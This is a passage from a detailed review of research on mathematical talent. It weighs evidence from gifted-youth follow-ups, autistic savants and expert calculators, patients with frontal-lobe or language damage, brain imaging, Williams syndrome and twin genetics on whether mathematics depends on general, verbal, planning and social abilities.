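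The personality results also call for some caution, because McCabe and colleagues compared the groups on 129 scales of interests, values, personality and preferences, separately for men and women. If the scales were independent, about six differences for each sex would reach statistical significance by chance. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on the overall pattern. The difference in working hours is more convincing, because it was fairly large for both sexes and fits what the men had said as students about how much they wanted to work.

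So among people who were already excellent at mathematics and science, drive and confidence probably helped determine who became a leader. That makes it harder to attribute the leaders' success to mathematical talent alone.

### Selection and family background

A timed written test will miss some mathematically talented children, because those who reason brilliantly but slowly, or who struggle to read the questions, may do badly. The school test that came first could exclude still more children with uneven abilities. Such children would provide the best evidence that mathematical talent can occur without strength in other skills. Because the tests can exclude them, their absence from the study is weak evidence of how many there are.

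Family background also complicates the results. The first group came mainly from around Baltimore, and children needed a school or parents who knew about the talent search, which probably favoured educated families. Well-off parents can pay for tuition and help with a first job. They can also provide plenty of books at home, which may make verbal scores look more closely tied to mathematical talent than they really are. Many participants also received accelerated teaching through the programme, so the results describe talented children who had help.

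The researchers' best reply is to compare participants with one another. Nearly all of them had unusual opportunities, yet those with higher scores at 12 still achieved more. The study's own list, *Principal Publications on Key Topics*, puts five papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified". The hypothesis is that extra ability stops mattering above some level. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) add that a study must meet four demanding conditions to detect such differences within the top 1 percent, so weaker studies may wrongly find none. Comparisons within the group reduce the problem of family background but do not remove it, because the higher-scoring children may also have had richer or better-educated parents.

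Early talent can be a very strong predictor of elite adult performance even if most elite adults did not stand out as children. A recent review in *Science*, as reported by the magazine *Nautilus*, found that outstanding young performers and outstanding adults in fields such as chess and science were mostly different people, which seems to challenge early selection. But if the top 1 in 10,000 children were 100 times as likely as others to reach an elite position, they would still hold only about 1 percent of those positions, because there are so few of them.

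The review also found that, among the very best adults, those who had performed better when young tended to reach a lower peak. Looking only at people who succeeded can produce this pattern by itself, because people who began slowly needed more additional strengths to get to the top than early stars did.

### Leadership posts and social skill

Many participants became executives or lawyers, so exceptional mathematical talent is compatible with a career that depends on dealing with people. This does not show that the talent caused their success, or that the average participant was good with people. Most also had very high verbal ability, which may have mattered more in these careers. Intelligence is only weakly correlated with leadership in general samples.

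"Leadership" also means different things in different studies. Of McCabe and colleagues' 152 leaders, only 4 qualified by being a senior executive at a Fortune 500 company and 14 by holding a senior government post. Most of the others qualified through tenure, publications or research grants, which someone with modest social skills might well obtain. Only about 13 had their graduate degree in mathematics.

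Gifted children do not appear to grow up unusually lonely or unhappy. In the 2014 survey, 82 percent of the men and 76 percent of the women were married, and the average participant was more satisfied with life than most people in general samples. *Ordinary extraordinary* (Likhanov, Tsigeman and colleagues, 2020) compared 973 adolescents selected for achievement in science and mathematics with 1,261 others, and described the differences in personality and psychological difficulties as "elusive".

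These results count against the stereotype of the miserable prodigy, but they come from self-report questionnaires. None of the follow-ups tested how well participants could judge what someone else was thinking or change another person's mind, and people who often misread their colleagues may still be happily married and satisfied with their lives.

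## Savants and expert calculators

Psychologists have studied a few of the brilliant calculators whom a written talent search would miss, usually one at a time. Most are autistic savants. Their cases show that mathematical talent can exist without general ability only if the skill is really mathematical and the person's general ability is low.

### A man without speech who recognised primes

The best-tested savant is a young autistic man whom researchers call Michael. The blog post *Verbatim* (2006), which quotes the original studies, reports that he has no speech, hardly uses written words and has no measurable vocabulary. Both his parents have degrees in mathematics. He can add, subtract, multiply, divide and factorise large numbers.

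The psychologists who studied Michael wondered whether he could recognise prime numbers, such as 13, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Nobody had asked him to do this before, so they had some primes slipped into a list of numbers for him to factorise. His mother said that when he came to them, "he looked at me as if I were mad."

In *Factors and primes* (Hermelin and O'Connor, 1990), Michael and a man without autism factorised numbers, recognised primes and produced primes. They made similar errors and used similar strategies, but worked at very different speeds. *Prime Number Identification in Idiots Savants* (Welling, 1994) reports that Michael was 20 and could recognise and produce five-digit primes within seconds, though not always correctly.

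Anderson, O'Connor and Hermelin (1998), in *A specific calculating ability*, then tested how he did it. They suspected that he divided each number by one prime after another and looked for a remainder. Testing 1,021 this way requires only the eleven primes up to 31. If 1,021 were the product of two smaller whole numbers, they could not both be 32 or more, because 32 × 32 is 1,024. One of them would be 31 or less, so a prime no larger than 31 would divide 1,021.

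| Divide 1,021 by | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 29 |

No division is exact, so 1,021 is prime.

Response times can show whether someone uses this method. A person who does will reject 1,023 almost at once, because it is divisible by 3. Rejecting 1,007 takes eight divisions, because its smallest factor is 19, and accepting 1,021 takes all eleven. A person who has memorised a list of primes has no reason to take longer over 1,007 than over 1,023.

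Michael was generally faster than a control subject who was good at calculation and reported using the division method, but their times followed the same pattern. In a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues measured how long mathematics students took to divide by different primes, and used these times to predict how long a whole test should take. The predictions fitted both the students' and Michael's times well, but a model based on memory did not.

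Yamaguchi (2009), in *Savant syndrome and prime numbers*, finds the feat less impressive than it sounds because the sums were not very hard. The largest number in the 1998 experiments was 993, so testing for division by eleven primes was enough, and the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5. Michael's results from 1990 are consistent with dividing by only 2, 3 and 5. Yamaguchi is right about the sums, but a man with no measurable vocabulary apparently carried out a procedure with several steps and applied it to a kind of question that was new to him. This is good evidence that this much mathematics does not require language.

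Michael's case is much weaker evidence that a person can be good at mathematics without general ability. Anderson and colleagues also measured his inspection time, which is how long a person needs to see a simple figure to judge it correctly. People with higher IQs tend to need less time, and Michael needed far less than his IQ would predict. He also had an isolated high score on Raven's matrices, a test of fluid reasoning. A person without language will score low on an IQ test that depends on words, so Michael's IQ probably understates how well he can reason.

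Welling found the same thing in other savants who were strong at arithmetic. One had a high score on Raven's matrices and another did well at copying patterns with blocks. He knew of no such scores among savants whose arithmetic was weak. He argues that anyone who can really multiply and divide must be capable of some abstract thinking, whatever their IQ.

### A boy with a low reasoning score

A recent case doesn't fit Welling's pattern. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Brain development of a school-aged boy with autism spectrum condition*, describe an autistic boy of nearly nine with an IQ of 54. He scored 50 on Raven's matrices and understood about as many words as a typical child of four. Yet he scored in the top 5 percent for his age on a school arithmetic test with norms from 1,569 children.

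That test contained nothing harder than two-digit sums, so the researchers made up twenty multiplication problems. In five minutes, he got all ten of the two-digit problems (such as 47 × 86) and eight of the ten three-digit ones right, which few adults could do.

The boy is very unusual, but he does not rule out a general factor that influences calculation. In the model by Niileksela and colleagues, the effect of *g* on calculation was 0.52. If we treat that as the correlation between IQ and calculation, and assume normal distributions, about 1 in 13,000 children with an IQ of 54 should reach the top 5 percent in calculation.

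His reasoning score may also be too low, because he has an attention disorder and is hard of hearing in one ear, which could have made it harder for him to understand the instructions for the pattern test. Even so, he is better evidence than Michael that someone can calculate very well while reasoning poorly about other things.

### Seeing primes without calculating

Michael and the boy can do arithmetic, but some savants reportedly name primes even though they cannot multiply or divide. Welling proposed that these people see a visual pattern instead of calculating.

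People tend to see six dots as two groups of three or three groups of two. Seven dots can't be split into equal groups, so they look like a single clump. A child who spent years picturing numbers as groups of objects might notice that some numbers never divide evenly, and come to treat them as special without knowing what a prime is.

Welling suggested two tests. First, the largest prime that such a savant can recognise should be about as large as the biggest collection whose number they can see at a glance. This makes the theory hard to believe for large numbers, because most people can take in only about four objects without counting, and a savant would have to picture more than 100,000 to see that a six-digit number is prime. Second, savants should reject a number faster when its smallest factor is small, since two equal groups are easier to see than nineteen. This test would not help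 much, because a person who divides by 2, then 3, then 5 would show the same pattern.

Memory can also replace calculation. Welling describes an autistic girl who became fascinated by numbers and worked systematically through their factors. By age 13, she knew the prime factors of every number up to 1,000, though she later lost interest.

### The twins who exchanged primes

The most famous prime-naming savants are a pair of twins whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks met in a state hospital in 1966 and described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). They were 26 and already well known for calendar calculation. Sacks believed they could not do even the simplest sums.

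Sacks found the twins in a corner, taking turns to name six-digit numbers and smiling at each one. He wrote the numbers down, looked them up at home and found they were all prime. The next day he brought his book of primes and offered the twins an eight-digit one. They thought for half a minute or more, then smiled. One twin replied with a nine-digit number, and Sacks offered a ten-digit prime from the book. An hour later the twins were exchanging twenty-digit numbers, which he had no way to check.

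If all this were true, it would be very hard to explain. Proving by division that a number just under a million is prime takes more than 150 divisions, and a ten-digit number takes thousands. But critics have found serious problems with the report:

- **The book:** Sacks said that it listed primes of up to ten digits. Yamaguchi points out that even the most modest estimate would require about 50 million entries. At 500 to a page, that is 100,000 pages. When Yamaguchi asked, Sacks replied that he no longer had the book and that it might have gone up to only eight digits. In that case, he could not have found his ten-digit prime in it.
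- **The test:** The Dutch mathematician Pepijn van Erp wondered why Sacks never offered the twins a number that looked prime but wasn't, as George Johnson reports in Discover Magazine's *Oliver Sacks and the Amazing Twins* (2013). They might have smiled at that too.
- **The record:** Sacks was apparently the only witness. He published the story almost twenty years later and seems not to have kept the longer numbers. By then, the twins lived apart and had lost the skill.
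- **The arithmetic:** An earlier researcher had reported that one twin could add three-digit numbers, so it is doubtful that they could calculate nothing.

Johnson thinks it more likely that someone had taught the twins a few six-digit primes, or that they came up with some by chance. Chance could explain one or two. About 1 in 13 six-digit numbers is prime, and the share rises to about 2 in 7 if the twins avoided multiples of 2, 3 and 5. Even then, four primes in a row would happen only about once in 150 tries.

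Yamaguchi is inclined to believe the account of the six-digit primes and suggests that the twins tested each number by dividing it by only a few dozen small primes. If they used the first 50, they would wrongly accept only about 3 in every 100 six-digit numbers. Those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the numbers they accepted, so they would also have needed some luck to produce a list with no errors.

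Sacks's impression that they did not understand division is not conclusive, because some people can do a calculation in one setting but not in another. Yamaguchi cites a boy with an intellectual disability who, when asked for 1981 − 1963, guessed 9,000 and then 3. He usually answered correctly when asked how old someone born in 1963 would be in 1981. Similarly, the working children in India could work out a customer's change but could not do a sum on paper.

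### Calendar calculation

The twins' better-documented skill was naming the day of the week for a given date. This is a much more common savant skill than recognising primes, and the calendar's regularity makes it easier than it looks. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so each date moves forward one weekday a year, and a leap day moves it one more. Over 28 years, which normally include seven leap days, a date moves forward 35 weekdays, or exactly five weeks, so the calendar repeats. For example, 7 February was a Monday in both 1972 and 2000. Century years without a leap day, such as 1900, break this cycle, but the full pattern repeats every 400 years.

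There are shortcuts within a year too. March and November always begin on the same weekday, so anyone who knows the weekday of 1 March also knows that of 1 November.

O'Connor and Hermelin (1984), in *Idiot savant calendrical calculators*, tested whether savants use such rules or simply remember calendars. In 1983, they asked eight savants about dates in five years between 1963 and 1993. The savants were fastest for 1983, and were slower and made more mistakes on dates further in the past or future. O'Connor and Hermelin concluded that memory alone could not explain the skill. The result isn't decisive, because someone who studied calendars would probably also know the current year best and be slower on distant ones.

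Later evidence that calendar calculators use rules is stronger. Heavey (1996), in *Memory in the Calendar Calculating Savant*, compared ten calendar calculators with people of the same age, verbal IQ and diagnosis. The calculators remembered more calendar items but were no better at remembering anything else, and several experiments suggested that they organised their knowledge by the calendar's own rules. Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, cite research in which savants named the day for 1 November faster if they had just answered a question about 1 March, which would not happen if they were recalling dates from a memorised list.

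The range of dates is also evidence against the idea that calendar calculators rely on memory alone. Pring, in *Savant Talent*, describes a savant known as H.P. who took 51 seconds to find the weekday for 7 January in the year 613. Some calculators can find weekdays across a range of 40,000 years. They also can't all be picturing a printed page, since one was blind from birth and had no Braille calendar.

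Few savants can explain their methods. Pring suggests that they learn the rules from many examples, much as children learn the grammar of their first language. This kind of learning varies little with IQ, which would explain how people with low IQs can master calendar calculation. Several studies have found that savants with higher IQs perform better, so general ability still seems to help. O'Connor and Hermelin found no link between IQ and speed, but they tested only eight people, so even a correlation of 0.7 would not have been statistically significant.

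Ordinary people can learn the basics of calendar calculation quickly. Hughes and colleagues taught three groups some calendar rules for a single year, 2015, in about 35 minutes. Adults without autism then got roughly three quarters of the dates right. Autistic adults who reported other savant skills were no more accurate, but they took longer over the harder questions (18 seconds on average compared with 12), perhaps because they checked their answers more. Most people may therefore lack the interest rather than the ability. Welling quotes two psychologists who thought that a person of normal intelligence would struggle to spend so many hours on the calendar "because so many other things are interesting".

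### Expert calculators with high general ability

Some of the best calculators have no developmental condition. G.M., a German world champion in mental calculation, has two doctorates and a master's degree in computer science. In *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition*, Krause, Dresler and colleagues (2019) could only estimate that his IQ was above 160, because he scored beyond the top of the scale on tests of reasoning and mental speed.

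Researchers showed G.M. numbers of 100 or 120 digits, each the product of 20 six-digit primes, and asked him to find one of the primes. He had a list of all the primes up to a million, so he could check that his answer was on it. He was right more than 90 percent of the time. G.M. has practised mental calculation since he was three, so even his skill does not come from talent alone.

Y.V., a Spanish speaker with postgraduate training in mathematics and computer science, can name the weekday for up to 93 dates in a minute. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* (Minati and Sigala, 2013) reports that he scored 157 on Raven's matrices, compared with an average of about 98. He is outgoing and scored 13 on a questionnaire about autistic traits, where a score of 32 suggests autism. He has also published an explanation of his method, which takes an average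 of four additions and three divisions per date.

Y.V. showed the same pattern as the savants in the 1984 study. Asked whether a given date was a Monday, he was right 97 percent of the time for dates within a few decades of the present and 77 percent for dates in the 18th and 23rd centuries, and he took longer on the distant dates. Minati and Sigala think he has practiced enough to recall much of what he needs for familiar dates but has to work out the distant ones. If so, the savants may also have combined memory with rules.

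A person's skill with dates tells us very little about the rest of their mind. Y.V. follows an algorithm that he can write down, while a savant may have absorbed the same regularities without being able to state them. Even one person's results can be hard to interpret. Pring reports that H.P. recognised 6,907 as prime in 5.5 seconds but needed 34.7 seconds for 4,517. Fully testing 6,907 by dividing by primes takes 23 divisions, and 4,517 takes only 19, so he may have remembered the larger number.

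### Do savants pay for their skill in social understanding?

Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital suggested that autistic people who take little interest in others have more time and attention to develop a skill. If that were the main reason for savant talent, savants should have worse social skills than other autistic people.

Hughes and colleagues used questionnaires to compare 44 autistic adults who reported a skill beyond the general population's, including 16 with a mathematical skill, with 36 autistic adults who reported none. The groups did not differ in social skills or communication, but the savants reported more interest in systems and technical matters, stronger reactions to sights and sounds, and a greater need to get things "just right".

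So a lack of interest in people does not seem to turn autistic people into savants. An obsessive interest in the skill is a more likely explanation, since it would lead to far more practice. But the participants rated themselves, and nobody tested their talents. Most of the autistic participants had a diagnosis of Asperger syndrome, a form of autism without general intellectual disability, so the results may not apply to people like the boy with an IQ of 54.

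### Testing a number and proving a theorem

Primes illustrate the difference between calculation and proof. Eleven divisions are enough to show that 1,021 is prime, but showing that there are infinitely many primes requires a proof, because testing covers only one number at a time.

Euclid proved that no finite list contains all the primes. Multiplying the primes on any finite list together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. That number has at least one prime factor, which must therefore be missing from the list. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

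A good savant calculator could probably find the factors 59 and 509, but the proof requires someone to think of multiplying the primes and adding 1, and to see that the argument works for every list of primes. Even the division method depends on a small proof that it is safe to stop at 31. Michael's response times suggest that he used this method, but they don't show whether he knew why it works.

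No savant with low general ability is known to have produced an original proof or a new theorem. Welling's review of prime-naming savants describes lists, factors and tables, but no proofs, and later studies of savants report none. The nearest thing to a mathematical contribution came from the 19th-century calculator Zacharias Dase, who spent twelve years making tables of factors and primes for the seventh million and nearly all of the eighth. Sacks quotes a 1903 account that calls him "singularly devoid of mathematical grasp". Welling describes his general intelligence as very low, but IQ tests did not exist in Dase's lifetime.

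The absence of proofs by savants is only moderate evidence that proof requires high general ability. Researchers tested savants on numbers and dates, not theorems, and a man without language could not have written an ordinary proof even if he had thought of one. Formal proofs might suit some savants better because they use exact symbols instead of sentences, but none of these studies tried to teach formal proof.

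One experiment suggests that a savant's skill with rules can extend beyond his speciality. In *Numbers and Letters*, Pring and Hermelin (2002) gave an autistic calendar calculator unfamiliar tasks that linked letters to numbers, and compared him with a departmental secretary and a professor of mathematics. He mastered the rules so easily that Pring and Hermelin credited him with a mental flexibility beyond calendar calculation. Formal proof also involves learning rules, but it is harder to choose which of many permitted steps will lead to the theorem.

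Alexander Aitken and John Conway, both distinguished university mathematicians, had the calendar skill and also produced original mathematics. Minati and Sigala cite them as examples of calendar calculators with normal cognition and behaviour.

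## Brain injury, brain imaging and genetics

Savants have uneven abilities from childhood, but a brain injury can also make a previously unimpaired adult lose one ability and keep others. Patients with such injuries provide some of the best evidence that people can lose the ability to plan and still reason well, or lose grammar and still do arithmetic.

### Planning failures in people with high IQs

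In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant known as E.V.R. He had a brain tumour at 35, and the operation to remove it damaged the lower middle part of both frontal lobes, just above the eyes. Before this he was happily married with two children and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*. Afterwards he lost a series of jobs, went bankrupt in a business venture and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he compared each one's seating plan, menu and management.

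His IQ remained so high that people suspected him of faking his problems. When Damasio and a colleague later gave him made-up social dilemmas, he suggested sensible solutions. He seems to have known what a person ought to do but been unable to do it in his own life.

Similar injuries can have milder effects. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with severe frontal damage whose work and social life stayed largely intact, although standard tests missed some problems with his decisions. His injury was on one side of the brain, which may be why he did better. E.V.R.'s case is still enough to show that a high IQ does not guarantee an ability to plan.

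Problems like his are hard to detect in a clinic, where an examiner chooses each question and says when to stop. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, therefore gave three patients with frontal injuries some open-ended tasks. One was to run errands in a shopping street near a London hospital. Some were simple, such as buying a brown loaf, but others took more thought, such as finding the facts needed for a postcard. The patients had to follow rules, including spending as little money as possible, and decide for themselves what to do next. In a second test, they had to divide a short period among six simple tasks.

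All three patients had severe difficulties and typically spent too long on one task. Yet all three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal-lobe function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not recall it later unless something around them prompted it. For example, someone who means to buy stamps may remember when they pass a post office, but nothing in the street reminds them to move on to another errand.

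Most mathematics examinations have the same weakness as the clinical tests, because someone else chooses the problems and sets the time limit. A mathematician with E.V.R.'s difficulties might still solve assigned problems but be unable to run a research project, which requires deciding which questions to pursue and when to give up. Proving a theorem that someone else has stated formally is more like taking an examination than running a research project.

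### How much of the problem is poor reasoning?

A high IQ score can be misleading after damage to the frontal lobes. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* reports the explanation that older intelligence tests measured too little fluid reasoning, so a patient who had become much worse at solving new problems could still score well through vocabulary and general knowledge.

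In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), Roca, Parr and colleagues tested whether patients with frontal damage did worse on other tests than healthy people with equal fluid reasoning. They first gave a fluid reasoning test to 44 patients and 33 healthy people of similar age and estimated IQ before the damage. The patients averaged 91 and the healthy people 104. For most of the other tests, the researchers used 21 of the patients and 25 new healthy people.

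| Test | Patients | Healthy people | Gap after adjusting for fluid reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards by an unstated rule that changes several times (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Listing words that begin with given letters (words) | 34.1 | 42.1 | No |
| Choosing between risky and safe decks of cards (safe minus risky choices) | −1.2 | 13.8 | No |
| Dividing time among jobs in a hotel (seconds from the ideal) | 585 | 319 | Yes |
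| Explaining proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Spotting tactless remarks in stories (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |

The hotel task is a desk version of the errands. People have 15 minutes and five jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading, and must try all five although there is no time to finish any. The ideal is to spend three minutes on each. Someone who spent all 15 minutes on one job would be 12 minutes over on it and three minutes under on each of the other four, a total of 1,440 seconds from the ideal.

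A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the patients' weaker fluid reasoning would account for about 4.3 of their 4.9 extra errors in card sorting. It would account for only about 50 of their 266 extra seconds on the hotel task, if the smaller group had the same 13-point disadvantage. Because the fluid reasoning test is imperfect, adjusting for it removes too little, but the measurement error would have to be very large to explain the remaining 216 seconds.

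Kovács and Conway's theory of *g* suggests that people who are strong at mathematics but poor at planning should be rare, because both abilities need the same executive functions. Roca and colleagues' results fit that idea for the functions used in card sorting, but less well for managing several open-ended tasks at once, which seems to be partly a separate ability.

Other evidence makes reasoning and planning look even more separate. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that frontal patients listed fewer words than healthy people even after adjustment for fluid reasoning, whereas Roca and colleagues had found no clear gap. But none of these studies can show how often planning fails alone, because the worst-affected patients are usually missing. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions*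 excluded 78 patients, 60 of whom had little or no test data because they could not cope with the tests. Most of these 60 had very large injuries, and many had presumably lost both reasoning and planning.

### Mathematics without grammar

Order matters in both calculation and grammar. Swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer, just as swapping the nouns in "the man killed the lion" changes who died. Some researchers have therefore suggested that people use the mental processes of language to do mathematics.

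Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested this on three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. None could build a new sentence. When they had to match a sentence to one of two pictures, they did no better than someone guessing, but they could still calculate:

| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding written sentences like "the lion killed the man" (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
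| Subtractions in both orders, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Unfamiliar multiplication tables, such as the 13 times table (out of 36) | 36 | 32 | 33 |
| Expressions with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The brackets are the closest parallel to grammar because they put one expression inside another. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. Together, the men made only seven mistakes of this kind. They could also write ever larger numbers between two whole numbers without reaching the upper one. S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on.

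The three men still had some language. All of them could match most single words to pictures, and S.O., a former professor with advanced training in mathematics, could usually tell whether a written sentence was grammatical. S.A. and P.R. could not, but they calculated about as well as he did. S.O. could write the correct digits for every quantity but the correct number word for only 14 percent of them, so the men weren't silently using words to do the sums.

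Many people with language disorders do have trouble with numbers. *Beyond language* compared 28 healthy people with 14 patients who had a progressive disease that makes it hard to find words, and found that the patients' calculation was badly impaired. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, which reviews this study, notes that the number problems remained after the researchers allowed for language ability, so poor language alone did not explain them. Varley suggested to Plus Magazine that the brain areas for mathematics and language may be so close together that one injury often damages both.

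These cases are good evidence that adults can do arithmetic without grammar. They are not direct evidence about proofs, although *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) cites later work in which a man with severe language loss could still do algebra.

### Brain networks for mathematics

To find out whether advanced mathematics also works without the brain's language areas, Amalric and Dehaene scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities specialists with the same level of education. The participants heard statements and had four seconds to decide whether each was true, false or meaningless. One mathematical statement was that a finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant. The nonmathematical statements were about nature and history, for example whether debtors in ancient Greece became slaves.

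The mathematicians did about equally well on the mathematical statements (63 percent right) and the general ones (65 percent). The humanities specialists got 64 percent of the general statements right but only 37 percent of the mathematical ones, where guessing would give 33 percent.

Thinking about mathematics activated areas towards the front, top and lower sides of the mathematicians' brains, in both hemispheres. Algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated much the same areas. Simple sums and the sight of numbers activated them too, even in the humanities specialists. Language areas responded while people listened to a statement, but they barely overlapped with the areas that mathematicians used to think about it.

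Separating mathematics from general reasoning is harder. The mathematical areas coincide with the multiple-demand network, which is active in many kinds of difficult problem solving. Barbey, Colom and colleagues, in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, mapped the brain injuries of 182 patients. They linked low scores on both *g* and executive function to damage in frontal and parietal areas, which include parts of this network.

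Amalric and Dehaene reply that the network cannot be responding only to difficulty, because the easiest mathematical statements activated it more than the hardest general ones. That is a good reply to the claim that any hard question will activate it. But people answer history questions largely from memory, so the comparison does not show whether an unfamiliar non-mathematical problem, such as how to organise a journey, would use the same areas as mathematics.

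Programming is probably a better guide to formal proof than a four-second judgement. Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2020) scanned people as they read code and found strong activity in the multiple-demand network but only weak and inconsistent activity in language areas. If formal proof is similar, it should be separable from fluent language but much less so from general reasoning.

One area on the right side of the brain also responded less to pictures of faces in mathematicians than in humanities specialists. Amalric and Dehaene did not test the participants' social skills, so this finding does not show why some mathematicians misread other people. They say they do not know whether the difference affects behaviour or whether mathematical training caused it. Daniel Ansari, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*,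 suggests teaching advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians, which would help to separate the effects of training from earlier differences.

### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome is the usual example of the opposite pattern, with good social and verbal skills but poor mathematics. People with the syndrome lack 25 to 27 genes on one copy of chromosome 7. They typically are friendly and talkative and readily approach strangers, but have great difficulty drawing and building patterns.

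In *Concurrent predictors of mathematics achievement for 9-year-old children with Williams syndrome*, Guimaraes and Mervis (2024) tested 72 children. On scales where the average for all children is 100, these children averaged 71 for verbal ability, 77 for nonverbal reasoning, 55 for spatial ability, 64 for calculation and 58 for mathematical problem solving.

So the children's language was better than their mathematics but still well below average. Their verbal ability was about 13 points higher than their problem solving. About one child in six in the general population has at least as large a gap in favour of language, if the two abilities correlate at 0.56, as vocabulary and problem solving did in the large synthesis by Niileksela and colleagues. Some of the children with the syndrome did much better than its reputation suggests, and the highest calculation score was 107.

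Verbal ability, nonverbal reasoning, spatial ability and working memory together explained 71 percent of the variation in the children's mathematical problem solving, and Guimaraes and Mervis note that the same abilities predict mathematics in other children. The children seem to be poor at mathematics largely because they are weak in these abilities, so the syndrome does not impair mathematics alone.

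People can also be sociable without understanding others well. Children with Williams syndrome do no better than other children with similar intellectual disabilities on tests of understanding what someone else believes, and many adults with the syndrome find it hard to keep friends. It takes much less understanding to approach a stranger cheerfully than to work out what would change the stranger's mind.

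Williams syndrome and Varley's patients therefore show a double dissociation between language and mathematics only in a loose sense. Varley's patients lost grammar as adults but kept their arithmetic. The children with Williams syndrome have lifelong weaknesses in both language and mathematics, though their mathematics is worse. The case for a double dissociation between mathematics and social understanding is weaker still, because social understanding in Williams syndrome isn't especially good.

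### Shared genetic influences

Genetic studies suggest much closer links between mathematics and other abilities. Most of them compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half the genes that vary between people. Suppose one twin's mathematics score correlates with the other twin's reading score at 0.50 in identical pairs and 0.33 in fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives 0.34, which is the part of the correlation due to shared genetic influences. If mathematics and reading correlate at 0.65 within the same child, those influences account for about half that correlation.

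The figures in this example are invented, but the result is close to what Oliver Davis and colleagues (2014) found in *The correlation between reading and mathematics ability at age twelve has a substantial genetic component*, a study of 12-year-olds from nearly 2,800 British families. They compared twins and also checked whether unrelated children with slightly more similar DNA had more similar scores. They estimated that shared genetic influences explain around half of the correlation between reading and mathematics. The other half must come from things like schools and homes.

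An earlier study by Yulia Kovas and colleagues (2005) used almost 3,000 pairs of seven-year-old twins to estimate genetic correlations, which measure how much the genetic influences on two abilities overlap. The genetic correlation was 0.74 between mathematics and reading and 0.67 between mathematics and *g*. About a third of the genetic variation in mathematics was independent of both reading and *g*.

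Later work has found the same pattern at other ages. Kaili Rimfeld and colleagues (2015) analysed the exam results of 12,632 British twins at 16 and found that many of the same genes affect different subjects, even after allowing for intelligence. Javier de la Fuente and colleagues (2021) used DNA from hundreds of thousands of British adults to study seven mental tests, including a planning puzzle like the Tower of London. On average, a single genetic factor explained 58 percent of the genetic variation in a test, but the share ranged from 9 to 95 percent across the tests.

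This is compatible with the evidence from brain injuries, because a stroke destroys one part of a developed brain, whereas a gene can affect the whole brain as it grows. A gene can also act indirectly. If it makes reading easier, a child may learn more from a mathematics textbook, and the gene will appear to influence both reading and mathematics.

Shared genetic influences also allow for uneven talent. With a genetic correlation of 0.67, and assuming bell curves, about one in 28 children whose genetic endowment for mathematics is two standard deviations above average would have a below-average genetic endowment for *g*. Spearman's correlation between mathematics and French gives the same share. Genetic studies explain why talents usually go together, but they do not show that a child needs one talent to have another.

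### Losing an ability and failing to develop it

An adult can lose an ability that was essential for learning another and still keep the second. A person who becomes deaf at 40 can still read, but children born deaf often find it much harder to learn to read, because they have not heard the language that the letters represent. Varley's patients had learned arithmetic with normal language, so their cases leave open the possibility that a child needs language to acquire mathematics, according to The Psychologist. Planning could be similar, if it is needed for the years of organised study it takes to become a mathematician but less so for using what one has learned.

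There is some evidence that language helps people start learning arithmetic. Varley and colleagues cite studies of Amazonian peoples whose languages have few number words and who have trouble with exact quantities. Number words may help a child grasp that seven is exactly one more than six, even if an adult can later work with digits alone. But Varley and colleagues also cite children with language impairments who develop good mathematical skills, and the savant Michael learned to factorise numbers without speech. Language is therefore probably useful for learning arithmetic but not strictly necessary. This would fit the theory that abilities become correlated because developing one helps develop the others.

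Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, followed children from preschool into the first years of school and scanned them while they listened to mathematical sentences. The brain network that responds to mathematics was already in place before formal schooling, which then refined it. But preschool children have already been talking for years, so the result cannot show whether the network would develop without language.

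The age of injury makes a clear difference to planning and social behaviour. Two patients whose frontal lobes were damaged before they were 16 months old grew up with roughly normal intelligence scores. One made no plans for her future and, like E.V.R., could not keep a job. Both reasoned poorly about social dilemmas and had apparently never learned the rules of social life. E.V.R. had learned those rules before his operation and could still say what someone should do in such a dilemma.

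Their cases show that a child can develop ordinary general intelligence but not the ability to manage their own life. But neither patient was reported to have a talent for mathematics, so it is unknown whether a child with such an early injury could learn enough to do original research.

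## Eminent mathematicians: tests, personality studies and careers

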